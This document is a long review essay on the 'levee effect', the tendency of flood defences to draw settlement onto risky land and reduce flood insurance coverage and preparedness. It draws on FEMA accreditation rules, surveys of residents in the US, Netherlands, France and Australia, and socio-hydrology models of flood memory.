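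This is far below the break-even point for a levee that cuts the yearly chance of flooding from one in ten to one in a hundred. With 50% more houses, the expected yearly loss would be 15% of what it would be without the levee. If residents also became less prepared, and lost three quarters of the value of flooded property instead of half, it would be about 22%. On the best available estimate, then, the levee would still prevent most of the average loss, but the rare flood that got past it would cost up to 2.25 times as much as the same flood would have cost without it.

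This reassuring arithmetic fails in two situations. One is a small improvement to an existing levee. Raising it from the 50-year to the 100-year level only halves the yearly chance of overtopping, so a 2.25-fold increase in the damage would outweigh the benefit. None of these studies settles whether a small improvement attracts as much building as a new levee.

A 50% increase is also a poor measure of the effect on empty land, where almost nobody would have built without the levee. The Corps' 1962 survey found no existing buildings worth protecting in New Orleans East, so if the levee made building there possible, it is responsible for nearly all of the later exposure. A few cases like this would barely change an average over thousands of levees, but they are the ones that can end in catastrophe.

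Ding and colleagues found that the levee effect weakened and then reversed from the late 1970s, with building speeding up less in protected floodplains than in their counties. They attribute this to federal and local rules on floodplain building, which is plausible. But some of the reversal could have happened without new rules. The Corps' levee building had peaked in the 1960s, so most levees were old by the 1980s, and Georgic and Klaiber found that the effect fades as a levee ages. Protected land also fills up, which leaves less room to build.

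More recent figures are consistent with a reversal but don't explain it. Route Fifty's *The US is finally curbing floodplain development, new research shows* (2024) reports that developers have built 844,000 homes on American floodplains since about 2000, fewer than if they had chosen from the available plots at random. This was true in more than three quarters of the places studied. However, the figure covers floodplains in general, not only land behind levees. If it is based on federal flood maps, it may also leave out much of the land behind FEMA-recognised levees.

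The levee effect probably varies so much from place to place that a national figure is of limited use to any one town. In *Uncertainty in Household Behavior Drives Large Variation* (2025), Bhaduri, Pollack and colleagues ran simulations in which the strength of the effect depended on population growth, the chance of levee failure and how much households dislike risk. It also depends on where levees are built, which officials can control. Pinter objects to levees like those at Natomas but not to levees around downtown Sacramento, where the buildings already stand. Similarly, when Ouazad and Kahn used their model to redesign the levees of St Louis, the best layout protected the crowded districts near the centre and left out thinly settled land to the northwest and south. Under this layout, house prices behind the levees rose by 7% instead of 19%, and fewer people moved out to the floodplain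 at the city's edge.

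## FEMA levee accreditation and the missing flood insurance

Extra houses behind a levee are a bigger problem if their owners have no flood insurance. Insurance doesn't reduce the damage, but it determines who pays for it and often whether a household can rebuild. In the United States, most flood insurance comes from the National Flood Insurance Program, which covers a house for up to $250,000 and its contents for up to $100,000. After a levee is built, residents may buy less of this insurance because they feel safer, or because the government no longer requires it once the levee is accredited.

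### How accreditation changes the map

FEMA, the federal emergency agency, runs the insurance programme and draws its flood maps. The maps label land that a 100-year flood would cover as a Special Flood Hazard Area. Anyone there with a federally backed mortgage must buy flood insurance, and the programme prohibits new building below the level of the 100-year flood.

A finished levee does not change any of this until FEMA accredits it. The levee's owner or the local government has to seek accreditation, and FEMA does not build, own or certify levees itself. The National Research Council's *Levees and the National Flood Insurance Program* (2013) explains that either a professional engineer or a federal agency that designs levees can certify one. The evidence must show that the levee can hold the 100-year flood with some height to spare and that it meets engineering standards. A government body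 must also control its operation and maintenance.

FEMA reviews the documents and, if they satisfy the rules, revises the map. The land behind the levee moves from the high-risk zone to "shaded Zone X", a category for moderate to low risk. Lenders no longer have to require flood insurance there, and the federal elevation rules stop applying. Until 2021, the change of zone also made insurance cheaper for anyone who still wanted it.

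After Hurricane Katrina, the Army Corps of Engineers certified New Orleans's rebuilt levee system and FEMA accepted it, so the new maps would show land behind the levees as protected, Insurance Journal (2014) reported. In the same year FEMA accredited the levees at West Monroe, Louisiana. The mayor told Insurance Journal (2014) that this would save people a lot of money, and that it was "a great comfort to know that these levees are sound". Accreditation gives some grounds for that comfort, since engineers have checked the levee against a standard. But a flood could still exceed that standard, and the new map gives residents little reason to think about one that does.

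### The yes-or-no line at the 100-year flood

In 1969 the housing department, which then ran the flood insurance programme, asked the University of Chicago to convene experts, who suggested the 100-year flood as an initial standard for mapping flood-prone land. The government did not choose this standard with levees in mind. Communities with levees soon asked for exemptions, and after congressional hearings in 1973 the programme began taking land behind 100-year levees out of the high-risk zone. Mapmakers often accepted a levee without inspecting it because the federal government had built it or it had survived a big flood.

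As early as 1980, the head of the federal insurance office warned FEMA's director that the 100-year flood was a low standard for densely populated places, and that a levee built to it gave less protection than raising each building to the same level. FEMA was also concerned that communities were building levees to exactly this height solely to be removed from the mapped flood zone. If so, the standard gave towns a strong reason to build to the 100-year level and much less reason to build higher.

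The table shows flood risk that the line does not show. It assumes low land that would flood one year in ten without a levee, and levees that fail only when a flood exceeds their limit. The second row applies the "without-levee" method, which FEMA used until 2013 to map land behind an unaccredited levee as if the levee were not there.

| Protection | Chance of at least one flood in 30 years | Zone on the map | Insurance required with a federally backed mortgage |
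|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 96% | High risk | Yes |
| Holds the 90-year flood | 28% | High risk | Yes |
| Holds the 100-year flood | 26% | Shaded Zone X | No |
| Holds the 500-year flood | 6% | Shaded Zone X | No |

FEMA's map puts land behind the 90-year levee in a different zone from land behind the 100-year levee, although the two levees give almost the same protection. It also puts land with a 26% chance of flooding in the same zone as land with a 6% chance.

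The map also doesn't show how deep a flood would be. A flood slightly larger than the 100-year flood would usually be shallow on natural ground just outside the floodplain. But land behind a levee can lie many feet below the river, and a breach can be most violent close to the levee. In 2006, a federal interagency committee complained that the maps did not identify these most dangerous areas, and that treating levees in a "binary manner" greatly under-represented residual risk. It proposed a separate zone, XL, for land that would be in the 100-year floodplain without its levee. Newer maps do mark areas behind accredited levees, but as shaded Zone X, which the National Research Council thought encouraged people to believe they were safe.

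The opposite error affects people behind levees that FEMA has not accredited. The Stanford Woods Institute's *Levee accreditation and its links to insurance costs in California* (2026) reports that unaccredited levees outnumber accredited ones by about ten to one and are mostly in rural areas. Between 2009 and 2020, households behind unaccredited levees paid roughly twice as much for flood insurance as they would have if FEMA had accredited the levee. FEMA replaced the without-levee method in 2013, but about 90% of California still relies on maps drawn before the change.

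Paying twice the price charged behind an accredited levee does not by itself mean that these households were overcharged, since many unaccredited levees are presumably weaker. It is hard to say how much weaker, because the public often has little information about their condition. The Stanford researchers have a stronger case when they say that a levee can provide real protection without meeting the standard, and that a map that ignores such a levee overstates the risk. They also point out that the levee owner has to pay for the engineering documents needed for accreditation. A poor district may therefore stay in the high-risk zone for lack of these documents, even if its levee is sound.

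### What happens to insurance when a levee goes up

*Levees* (Vinnakota and Ziff, 2023) uses the gap between a levee's construction and its accreditation by FEMA to separate two explanations for why people give up flood insurance. If the flood map were the only reason, people would give up insurance when the levee was accredited, but they would start earlier, when it was built, if the levee itself made them feel they could do without insurance.

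They combined the National Levee Database with counts of flood insurance policies from 1980 to 2022. Most of the 6,878 levees in the database have no recorded construction date, so the main analysis covers 165 levees, which protect parts of 195 towns and cities. They tracked the share of homes with flood insurance for three years before and after each levee was built, and compared it with the share in places that got a levee at least four years later, rather than with towns that never built one.

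After construction, the insured share fell by 1.6 percentage points from 8%, a relative fall of 20%. In a town of 1,000 homes, that means 80 policies before the levee and 64 after. The margin of error is wide, from almost no effect to about twice the estimate. The effect on people directly behind the levee may well be larger, because Vinnakota and Ziff counted a whole town as protected if any part of it was. Even so, most homes were already uninsured before the levee was built.

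Construction and accreditation dates were both available for 40 levees. Among these, construction lowered the insured share by 3.2 percentage points from 5.1%, and accreditation had no further statistically detectable effect. The fall therefore began while the old map, the old prices and the duty to insure still applied, which suggests that a levee lowers demand for insurance even without a change in the map.

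Vinnakota (2024) has since revised the finding on accreditation in *Essays in the Economics of Natural Disasters*. In a new analysis of the same 40 levees, accreditation raised the insured share by 2.4 points, recovering much of the loss and leaving a net fall of 16%. According to the current abstract on Vinnakota's website, the fall after construction was 61%, equal to $300 million of coverage, and accreditation recovered $160 million. Accreditation probably had this effect because it made insurance cheaper, which outweighed the end of the requirement to buy it. The 61% should not be applied to levees in general, because those 40 are much stronger than average, with a yearly chance of overtopping of about 0.26%, compared with 0.94% for the 165.

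The 2023 paper also estimated that levees had reduced household spending on insurance by $1.9 billion, but this figure is wrong. The calculation multiplies 8.6 million households by 0.20, as if one in five had dropped a policy, when only 8% had one to begin with. At the average premium of about $1,100, that 8% would have spent roughly $760 million in total, less than half of the supposed saving. The paper's own estimate of 1.6 percentage points implies that spending fell by about $158 million. The 2024 version replaces the total with $183,325 per mile of levee but repeats the error, and the corrected figure is about $19,000.

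Other work also points to a fall in demand. The National Research Council cites a 2011 study by Carolyn Kousky, which found that people in the St. Louis area bought less flood insurance behind levees than in places without them. The council attributes this to residents seeing the land as safe. That is plausible, but people behind an accredited levee are also not required to buy insurance, which could produce the same pattern whatever they believed. Borsky and Hennighausen (2022), in *Public flood risk mitigation and the homeowner's insurance demand response*, compared communities in a federal scheme that rewards flood precautions. Measures that made floods less likely reduced the demand for insurance, while efforts to inform people about the risk increased it.

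This evidence doesn't prove that people behind levees misjudge their risk. Suppose a flood would do $100,000 of damage to a house, and a new levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 2% to 0.25%. The expected loss falls from $2,000 a year to $250. Under the old system the premium did not fall until FEMA accredited the levee, so the owner might have been paying $1,100 a year for a policy with an expected payout of $250. A well-informed owner could reasonably have cancelled the policy and bought another when the price fell, and the revised study found roughly this pattern. A household with few savings might still have been wise to keep the policy, because insurance is mainly useful for losses too large to bear.

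Some owners also have less to lose than the value of the house. The option of defaulting on a mortgage acts as a kind of insurance and reduces demand for flood insurance, according to Vinnakota and Ziff's summary of earlier work by Liao and Mulder. Insurance records show who is covered, but not whether the uninsured have misjudged the flood risk, have sensibly decided to accept it or expect someone else to pay.

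### Attempts to require insurance behind levees

In 1982, an earlier National Research Council committee proposed a solution to both mapping errors. It recommended requiring flood insurance on all land below the 100-year flood level unless a levee there could hold a 500-year flood. It also proposed lower premiums behind existing levees that could hold at least a 25-year flood. People behind a modest levee would have paid less than people with no levee, but they would still have been insured. FEMA's 1985 regulations set engineering criteria for accreditation but left out these proposals.

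After the Midwestern floods of 1993, a White House committee similarly recommended insurance, at prices based on risk, for everyone behind a levee too low for the "standard project flood". This is the flood expected from the most severe combination of weather and river conditions reasonably characteristic of a region. Neither Congress nor the administration acted on the recommendation.

Congress came closest to requiring flood insurance behind levees in 2011 and 2012. A Senate bill to reform the insurance programme would have extended the duty to insure to "areas of residual risk", including land behind levees. Senators from states with many levees objected that their constituents were already paying for protection through local taxes. The final law, the Biggert-Waters Flood Insurance Reform Act of 2012, left the requirement out but required FEMA to map areas of residual risk. The act mainly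 aimed to put the programme on a sounder financial footing by phasing out subsidies, and Congress later scaled back some of those reforms, according to the International Center for Law & Economics.

The objection about local taxes has some force as an argument for lower premiums. If a town has paid for a levee that cuts its flood risk by nine tenths, its residents should pay much less for insurance, but that does not mean they need none.

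Extending the insurance requirement to land behind levees would probably raise coverage, but it is also unclear by how much, and coverage would probably remain far from universal. Vinnakota and Ziff cite an estimate that only 48% of households in 100-year floodplains had flood insurance in 2019. Some of the others were not required to insure because they had no federally backed mortgage, but enforcement also varies between lenders.

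### Risk Rating 2.0

In October 2021 FEMA changed how it sets flood insurance prices. Under the old system, premiums depended mainly on the flood zone and a few features of the building. According to *The Price of Risk* (Fabian 2024), a single-family house without a basement would have cost the same to insure in Rhode Island as in Florida, where the risk is much higher, and the same whether it stood 10 feet from the coast or 100.

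The new system, Risk Rating 2.0, estimates each property's flood risk from its elevation, surroundings and other details. It accounts for levees directly, so an unaccredited levee can still lower the premium, and the premium for a house behind an accredited levee can reflect some of the remaining risk. The Stanford researchers report that the price gap between accredited and unaccredited areas has been narrowing as a result.

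The new system did not change the maps. FEMA still uses them to decide who must buy flood insurance, and accrediting a levee still removes land from the zone where that requirement and the building rules apply.

Fabian found that insurance prices can affect where people build. Fabian calculated what it would cost to insure a house on each plot of land in Florida and North Carolina under the old and new systems, then compared new building before and after the reform. Where premiums rose, the share of new development fell by 36% in North Carolina and 14% in Florida. A 10% rise in premiums reduced development by about 3.2% in North Carolina and 1.1% in Florida. Lower premiums made no difference in North Carolina, but in Florida they increased development by 13%.

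The reasons seem to differ between the states. In North Carolina the fall came mostly from places outside the official floodplain that had less experience of hurricanes. Fabian interprets this as buyers learning from the price about a risk they had not known of. In Florida the fall came mainly from floodplains and from places with many second homes. Fabian interprets this as moral hazard, with people building on land they knew to be risky until they had to pay more of the cost. The patterns fit these explanations, but the study did not include a survey of what people knew.

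Fabian did not study levees separately, and the data end in 2023, about two years after the reform. The North Carolina result is probably more relevant to land behind an accredited levee, which is also officially outside the high-risk zone. It suggests that an accurate price could discourage some of the extra building that a levee attracts. Other evidence on subsidies supports this. Peralta and Scott, in *Does the National Flood Insurance Program Drive Migration to Higher Risk Areas?*, found that joining the insurance programme increased the population of flood-prone communities more than safer ones.

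Higher prices also lead people to drop their insurance. *Effects of Risk-based Pricing Reform on Flood Insurance Uptake* (Gourevitch, Snyder and Kousky, 2025) estimates that up to 13% of the policyholders facing the reform's largest price increases gave up their policies, with particularly large declines in lower-income communities (reported in Claims Journal, 2025). So the same price rise can reduce building on risky land and leave more of the people already living there uninsured.

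Researchers disagree about which effect matters more. In *Optimal Flood Insurance in a Second-Best World*, Gruber and Solomon (2026) calculate that the best subsidy is 52%, close to its level before the reform. In their model, subsidised insurance reduces other costs to the government and protects households whose premiums would otherwise jump when their risk was reassessed. They find that these benefits significantly outweigh the cost of the riskier behaviour that a subsidy encourages.

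By 2026 the programme had about 4.7 million policies, down from 5.6 million in 2012. García (2026), in *Federal flood insurance carries 2 moral hazards*, notes that the law limits premium increases on primary homes to 18% a year, so FEMA does not expect to charge everyone the full price until around 2037. A premium that needs to double will take five renewals to do so. Accreditation has become somewhat more flexible, since FEMA now accepts an analysis of a levee's risk in place of some of the older structural tests, according to GEI Consultants' *Charting the Right Course Through the FEMA Levee Accreditation Process*. But a levee is still either accredited or not, and accreditation still ends the requirement to buy insurance. A homeowner behind an accredited levee can now get a price that reflects some of the remaining risk, but only if they choose to request a quote.

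## What people living behind flood defences believe about their risk

To find out what people behind a levee expect it to do, researchers have surveyed them.

### A subdivision below sea level

Ludy and Kondolf surveyed residents of Spanos Park West, a suburb of Stockton, California, built between 2000 and 2004 behind a levee that met the 100-year standard. The danger should have been easy to see, since the ground slopes from about sea level to 1.6 metres below it. The residents were also as likely as anyone to know about the risk, because they were well off and about three quarters of those who replied had a degree.

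The researchers sent a questionnaire to 500 of the 1,284 households, chosen at random. Excluding empty and foreclosed houses left 490 households, and 114 of them (23%) sent usable replies. Of the respondents, 59% rated their flood risk as low and 6% said they had none. A third said they knew the term "100-year flood", but only three people defined it correctly. The most common mistake was to think that a major flood comes once every hundred years.

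Only 6% had heard from an estate agent that the subdivision could flood. Two people had asked their agent whether the house was in a floodplain, and the agent had said no, which was correct according to FEMA's map. (California now sends a yearly notice to homes behind many levees, but only after people have bought them.)

Ludy and Kondolf's figures don't support their conclusion that residents believed the levee protected them from all flooding. Few people said they had no risk at all, and 42% were only somewhat confident in the levee or not confident at all, slightly more than the 39% who were confident or very confident. Residents who called their risk low were not clearly wrong either, since many people would call a 1% chance of flooding each year low. Most respondents thought a flood was about as likely as a house fire, which is better evidence of error because a flood is about six times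 as likely over a 30-year mortgage. When asked how deep the water would be if the levee broke, 46% were right, 28% didn't know and about a fifth guessed too low.

The insurance figure is also mixed evidence on whether residents were complacent. Of those who replied, 20% had flood insurance, compared with about 1% of homes outside mapped floodplains nationally. People who worry about floods may be more likely to answer a questionnaire about them, and the researchers did not follow up with households that didn't reply. But even if none of those households had insurance, the insured share would be nearly 5%. However, the national figure includes houses on hills, and one would hope for far higher coverage on land below sea level. Only 13% of respondents had made any general preparations for a flood, such as discussing evacuation routes.

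The survey is therefore stronger evidence that residents misunderstood the odds than that they felt perfectly safe. It can't show that the levee caused either belief, because Ludy and Kondolf did not survey a similar suburb without a levee.

### Trust in dikes and seawalls

About half of the Netherlands lies behind dikes. Terpstra and Gutteling surveyed 658 people there for *Households' Perceived Responsibilities in Flood Risk Management in The Netherlands* and found that they generally considered their flood risk low. Most (73%) held the government primarily responsible for protecting them against flood damage, though about half saw preparing for a disaster as a shared responsibility. Their perception of low risk may be accurate, since Dutch dikes are designed for floods expected once in 1,250 to 10,000 years.

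In *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta*, Mol, Botzen and colleagues (2020) compared homeowners' beliefs about flooding with official estimates. They surveyed 1,848 homeowners in 2018, most of them behind dikes with a legal standard of 1 in 1,250 years. About 28% said a flood would never reach their home. A somewhat larger group expected one at least every 100 years, including about 10% of all respondents who expected one at least every ten years. Most people overestimated the chance of a flood and underestimated how deep the water would be.

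The figure of 28% depends partly on how the researchers asked. That many people ticked a box marked "never" when asked for a number of years, but fewer than 15% of the same people said the chance was zero when they chose from a scale of words. The legal standard is also an imperfect measure of the actual risk, because a dike can fail in water it should have held. Someone who guessed 1 in 500 may therefore have been closer than the comparison suggests, though this hardly makes 1 in 10 a good estimate.

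Mol and colleagues found that people who trusted the authorities to maintain the dikes did not think a flood was any less likely. This seems to contradict Terpstra's earlier survey of 1,071 Dutch households, in which people with more trust thought a flood was less likely. The results may differ because Mol and colleagues compared people who were equally worried about floods. If trust lowers people's estimates of the risk mainly by making them worry less, this comparison would hide most of its effect.

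For *The Influence of Hazard Maps and Trust of Flood Controls*, Houston, Cheung and colleagues (2017) interviewed residents of Newport Beach, California, where seawalls protect much of the low ground near the harbour. Among the 152 people who knew about the flood defences, those who felt more secure because of them dreaded floods less and were less concerned about the damage. Some of the seawalls are nearly a century old, and they are not certified to hold a 100-year flood, so at least some of this sense of security was probably false.

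Houston and colleagues measured trust by asking how secure people felt given the defences. Feeling secure is nearly the same as feeling little dread, so answers about the two were likely to match. The sample also wasn't random, and some respondents joined through referrals.

Houston and colleagues' other result fits the usual account of the levee effect less well. After looking at a flood map, people who trusted the defences more also rated their own knowledge of where flooding could occur more highly. The researchers suggest that these residents had watched the seawalls and pumps at work and learned which streets were low. If so, their trust came partly from experience. But nobody tested what the residents knew, and there was no clear link between trust and self-rated knowledge before they saw the map.

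### Private precautions in the south of France

Beliefs matter for the levee effect mainly if they change what people do. For *The impact of flood management policies on individual adaptation actions*, Richert, Erdlenbruch and Grelot (2019) interviewed 331 people in 2015. The interviewees lived in flood-prone parts of 12 towns and villages, in two areas where flash floods had killed 35 people in 1999 and 26 in 2010. They were asked about eleven precautions, including pumps, raised ground floors and electrical wiring placed high on the walls, and who had installed them.

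Homes behind a dike were, on average, more than 40 percentage points less likely to have any of these precautions, after adjusting for factors such as distance from the river. The gap was only 12 to 16 points for precautions that the current household had taken itself. The larger figure includes work by builders and earlier owners, such as raising the ground floor, so it is a poor measure of what current residents believe. The smaller gap is still evidence for the levee effect, though owning the home or having lived through a flood in the area made more difference than the dike did.

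The gap largely disappeared in places covered by a state flood plan, which maps the danger and recommends or requires certain precautions. Richert and colleagues suggest that the plan may remind people that they live on risky land, which would change their beliefs, or that people may just be following its rules.

Richert and colleagues doubt that governments built dikes where households had failed to protect themselves. Most of the dikes were at least 50 years old, and few of the residents had lived there that long. It is harder to rule out that the residents were being sensible, because a pump is worth less behind a dike that makes floods rarer, and the study did not measure how likely each house was to flood. The evidence is also thin, since only about 50 of the people interviewed lived behind a dike, all in four towns.

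Residents' own explanations provide some support for the levee effect, though people are not always right about their own motives. Richert and colleagues cite an Italian survey by Scolobig, De Marchi and Borga in which households named flood defences as one of their three main reasons for not taking precautions.

### Launceston and Brisbane

In Launceston, Tasmania, levees protect about 3,000 properties and would overflow in a 200-year flood. For *Living behind the Launceston levee* (2022), Dufty and colleagues sent a survey to every address behind the levees and received 540 replies, a response rate of 19%. Only 15% of respondents knew how large a flood the levees could hold, and 63% overestimated it. About 42% believed that floodwater could not enter their home or business.

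Preparedness was low too. Only 41% said they had flood insurance, although another 27% weren't sure, and only 11% had a written emergency plan. False confidence doesn't clearly explain this. Dufty and colleagues found no reliable difference in insurance between people who knew their building could flood and people who thought it couldn't. The difference in written plans was closer to statistical significance, but belief may not have caused it. Businesses were both more aware of the risk than households and more likely to have a plan, perhaps for unrelated reasons.

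People in Launceston had low awareness and low preparedness, but there isn't good evidence that one caused the other. The price of insurance could partly explain its low take-up. The survey covered only two kinds of preparation and had no comparison area without a levee, so it doesn't rule out the levee effect.

Brisbane's main flood defence is Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of the city. Starominski-Uehara (2021), the only study in the systematic review to refute the levee effect, found that residents in the area the dam protects did not feel safe, because they remembered earlier floods, and continued to take precautions.

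But Brisbane had a devastating flood in 2011, with the dam already in place, and residents who were wary afterwards may have been much less so before. Later that year, researchers collected 62 questionnaires and 18 interviews in the city for *Response, recovery and adaptation in flood-affected communities in Queensland and Victoria*. Most respondents said they had known that their home could flood, yet the assumption that the dam had "flood proofed" Brisbane was widespread. Respondents may have overstated how much they had known, since they were answering a few months after the flood. Still, a person can know that a house stands on low ground and also think that the dam has dealt with the problem.

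### Who lives there, and which came first

Almost all these surveys were done only once, after the defence was built, so they can't show whether it made people less worried or attracted people who were never worried.

People living behind a levee may worry less about floods because worried buyers avoid moving there, rather than because the levee makes residents feel safe, which is the usual explanation. Suppose half of all house buyers worry about floods, and the worried ones are half as likely to buy behind a levee. Two unworried buyers would move in for every worried one, so only a third of the residents would be worried, even though the levee had not changed anyone's mind. An emergency planner would have the same problem under either explanation, because the residents would be unprepared.

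In Newport Beach, people who had lived longer in their homes dreaded floods less. Houston and colleagues say that these residents may have grown used to the risk, or that the more frightened ones may have moved out.

It is also unclear whether people's beliefs about risk come before their precautions or follow from them. A household that has moved its wiring up the wall and bought a pump has good reason to feel safer, so a survey could find low perceived risk among the best prepared people. Richert and colleagues left risk perception out of their analysis for this reason. The same problem may help explain why Bubeck, Botzen and Aerts (2012), in *A review of risk perceptions and other factors that influence flood mitigation*, found that few studies observed the expected link between perceiving a high risk and taking precautions. Another possible explanation is that awareness often has little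 effect on behaviour. Babcicky and Seebauer, in *Unpacking Protection Motivation Theory*, found that greater awareness of risk was more likely to prompt excuses for doing nothing, such as relying on public defences, than to prompt action.

Surveys taken before and after a defence is built would be better, but they are rare. *Flood levee influences on community preparedness* (Gissing and colleagues, 2018) reports that 50 business owners in Lismore, New South Wales, thought being prepared was less important than it had been before the town's 2005 levee. This is close to what the levee effect predicts, but it relies on the owners' memory of what they thought more than a decade earlier.

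Before Taiwan's government built a tunnel to divert floodwater from the Keelung River, more than half of survey respondents were pessimistic about future flooding. In a survey afterwards, 48% believed the tunnel could fully offset the effects of climate change, according to *Change in sediment transport regime of the Keelung River in Taiwan*. The surveys apparently asked different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain, but the later belief looks like overconfidence.

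Beliefs can also shift for reasons that have little to do with a new defence. *It's not just risk—it's responsibility* compares two nationally representative Dutch surveys, from 2020 and 2023. Although a major flood struck the country in 2021, people were less worried about floods in 2023, and the share who intended to protect their homes had fallen by 11.6 percentage points. The share who held the government responsible had risen by 12 points. Most people in a national sample would not have been flooded themselves, and some may have concluded that the country had coped. The Netherlands depended on dikes in both years, but someone who had seen only the 2023 survey might have attributed the low level of worry to them.

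## Models of how towns, levees and flood memory interact

The levee effect is supposed to build up over decades, but a survey or a count of houses shows a town at only one or two moments. Researchers in socio-hydrology, which studies water and society as one system, have tried to describe the process with equations. *Socio-hydrology* (Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues, 2013) proposed the model that much later work builds on. *Debates—Perspectives on socio-hydrology* (Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues, 2015) reduced it from eleven parameters to seven.

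### The equations

The shorter model follows three quantities. D is how densely people have settled the floodplain, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). H is the levee's height in metres, and M is the town's memory of floods.

Each high water has a natural level W, the height the river would reach if there were no levees. Levees confine the river and push it higher, so the actual level is W + ξH. If this is above the top of the levee, the flood destroys a share F of the settlement:

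F = 1 − exp(−(W + ξH) / α₁)

If the water stays below the top, F is zero. A flood changes the three quantities at once:

- D falls by F × D, the loss.
- M rises by the same amount.
- H rises by ε(W + ξH − H) in a town that builds levees, and stays the same in a town that doesn't.

Between floods, the quantities change gradually, at these yearly rates:

dD/dt = ρ(1 − D(1 + α₂M))

dM/dt = −μM

dH/dt = −κH

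(The paper puts the sudden and gradual changes into the same equations, which comes to the same thing.) The constants are as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the 2015 paper |
|---|---|---|
| α₁ | How slowly damage rises with water level | 10 m |
| ξ | Extra water level per metre of levee | 0.2 |
| ε | Safety factor when raising the levee | 1.1 |
| ρ | Speed of settlement | 0.03 a year |
| α₂ | How strongly memory holds settlement back | 5 |
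| μ | Speed of forgetting | 0.06 a year |
| κ | Speed at which the levee decays | 0.00002 a year |

With μ at 0.06, memory halves about every 12 years. Settlement density tends towards 1/(1 + 5M), where M is the town's memory of floods. A town with no memory eventually fills its floodplain, and one with a memory of 0.2 tends to leave half of it empty.

In this version a levee affects where people live only by preventing the small floods that would have refreshed their memory of flooding. In the 2013 version, raising the levee after a flood also halves the shock people feel, which represents a false sense of security.

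### Two towns under the same floods

Suppose two towns each start with 80% of the floodplain settled, no levee and no memory of floods. One builds or raises a levee after each flood that gets in, and the other never does. With the values above, the equations give the following results, where a loss of 100% would mean that a fully settled floodplain was destroyed.

| Year | Natural water level | Settled, no levee | Loss, no levee | Settled, with levee | Loss, with levee |
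|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 m | 80% | 31% | 80% | 31% |
| 10 | 4 m | 48% | 16% | 48% | 0 |
| 20 | 4 m | 39% | 13% | 53% | 0 |
| 30 | 4 m | 36% | 12% | 60% | 0 |
| 40 | 4 m | 36% | 12% | 67% | 0 |
| 50 | 4 m | 36% | 12% | 74% | 0 |
| 60 | 10 m | 36% | 23% | 79% | 53% |

After the first flood, one town builds a 5.5-metre levee, which keeps out the next five floods. By year 60, almost no memory of flooding remains and people have settled there again. The 10-metre flood then causes more than twice the loss it causes in the other town. Nearly all of this difference, known as the levee effect, comes from settlement. The levee's effect on the water level accounts for only about 3 of the 30 percentage points.

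The town without a levee shows the adaptation effect, in which places that flood often tend to suffer less from each later flood. Its losses from a 4-metre flood fall from 16% the first time to 12% by the third, because repeated floods keep people from moving back.

Di Baldassarre and colleagues ran their own experiment with a longer series of floods that grew worse over time. The town without levees, or "green" society, lost between 5% and 25% in each flood. The "technological" society, which built levees, lost nothing from 1955 to 2045 and then about 70% in 2048. When the researchers made people forget floods faster, the technological society's losses grew.

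They conclude that green societies tend to be less affected as floods get worse. That is true of the worst flood, but in the example above the town without a levee loses more in total over the 60 years, about 1.2 full floodplains compared with 0.85. Ciullo, Viglione and colleagues (2017), in *Socio-hydrological modelling of flood-risk dynamics*, ran the 2015 model with many random series of floods and also found that average yearly losses were much higher without levees, while the average loss per flood was higher with them.

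Neither measure includes the land's value to the people who use it. The town without a levee limits its losses by leaving nearly two thirds of its floodplain empty, and the 2015 model assigns no cost to this. The 2013 model did include economic growth, and its result depended on how well the levees were maintained. The town that could build levees cheaply grew the slowest when they lost about half their height in 200 years, but the fastest when they lost only about 5%, despite rare and catastrophic floods.

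### Comparing the models with real places

The best-known case of the adaptation effect is the River Meuse, which flooded in 1993 and again, to a similar height, in 1995. The second flood did much less damage, which supports the general idea. But two years is very little time for people to leave a valley, so better preparation is a likelier cause than the lower settlement density in the equations. There may also have been less left to destroy in 1995.

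Ciullo and colleagues compared the 2015 model with Rome and with Bangladesh, which they treated as a green society. In Bangladesh, a flood in 2007 did about half the damage of a similar one in the early 1970s. In Rome, the authorities raised the levees above the level of the December 1870 flood. The city has had no major flood losses since, and the population near the Tiber has grown steadily. The model reproduces both patterns. It also produces a sharp fall in flood awareness in Rome, but Ciullo and colleagues had no data on awareness there to test this. Another obvious explanation for the population growth is that Rome became the capital of Italy within months of the flood.

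In *The Value of Empirical Data for Estimating the Parameters*, Barendrecht, Viglione and colleagues (2019) used about 200 years of records from Dresden, Germany, to estimate the constants in a related model, including how quickly flood memory fades. The estimates fell within narrow ranges. Data on awareness mattered most for getting them right, but such data are also the scarcest. According to *An interdisciplinary research agenda to explore the unintended consequences*, the available household surveys in Dresden date from 2002, 2005–06 and 2013, and the second covered 21 households. Flood memory for most of the two centuries therefore appears to be inferred from the model. The narrow ranges mean that few values fit if the equations are right, but they don't show that the equations are right. The study also took the height of the defences as given, so it did not test whether floods lead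 to higher levees.

Some places have followed the pattern the loop predicts. The same research agenda cites a Dutch study in which the share of urban land in flood-prone areas dropped substantially after the 1953 flood, then rose again from about 27% to 31% as new defences were built. At Occhiobello, on the Po in Italy, population growth stopped abruptly after a levee failed in 1951 and resumed once higher levees were built.

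American evidence gives less support to the idea that floods hold settlement back. *The failed-levee effect* (Collenteur and colleagues, 2015) found that US counties with more flood damage had faster population growth, possibly because growing counties have more to damage. A closer study of places along the Mississippi that flooded in 1993 found no significant relationship. In the raw figures, growth there was slower just after the flood and faster a decade later. This pattern is consistent with fading memory but could be chance.

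### An estimate for the European Union

The models described so far treat a town as a single decision-maker. An agent-based model gives each household and government its own decision rule, then adds up the results. Haer, Husby and colleagues (2020) built one for the European Union up to 2050 in *The safe development paradox*.

Each regional government in the model compares the costs and benefits of higher dikes, either only after a flood ("reactive") or every six years ("proactive"). Households decide whether to flood-proof an existing home or elevate a new one. They overestimate the danger just after a flood and underestimate it after a period without floods. Population grows faster behind new dikes, at rates estimated from Dutch municipalities between 1960 and 2000.

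With proactive governments, expected yearly damage to homes in 2050 was about 4.5 billion euros, compared with about 10 billion with reactive ones. But damage from a 1,000-year flood rose by 8.6% on average and by 5.9% in the median region. Between 2% and 5% of regions had increases of 30% or more, and in London the increase was 22 million euros per square kilometre. On these figures, the levee effect is real but far too small to cancel the benefit of higher dikes.

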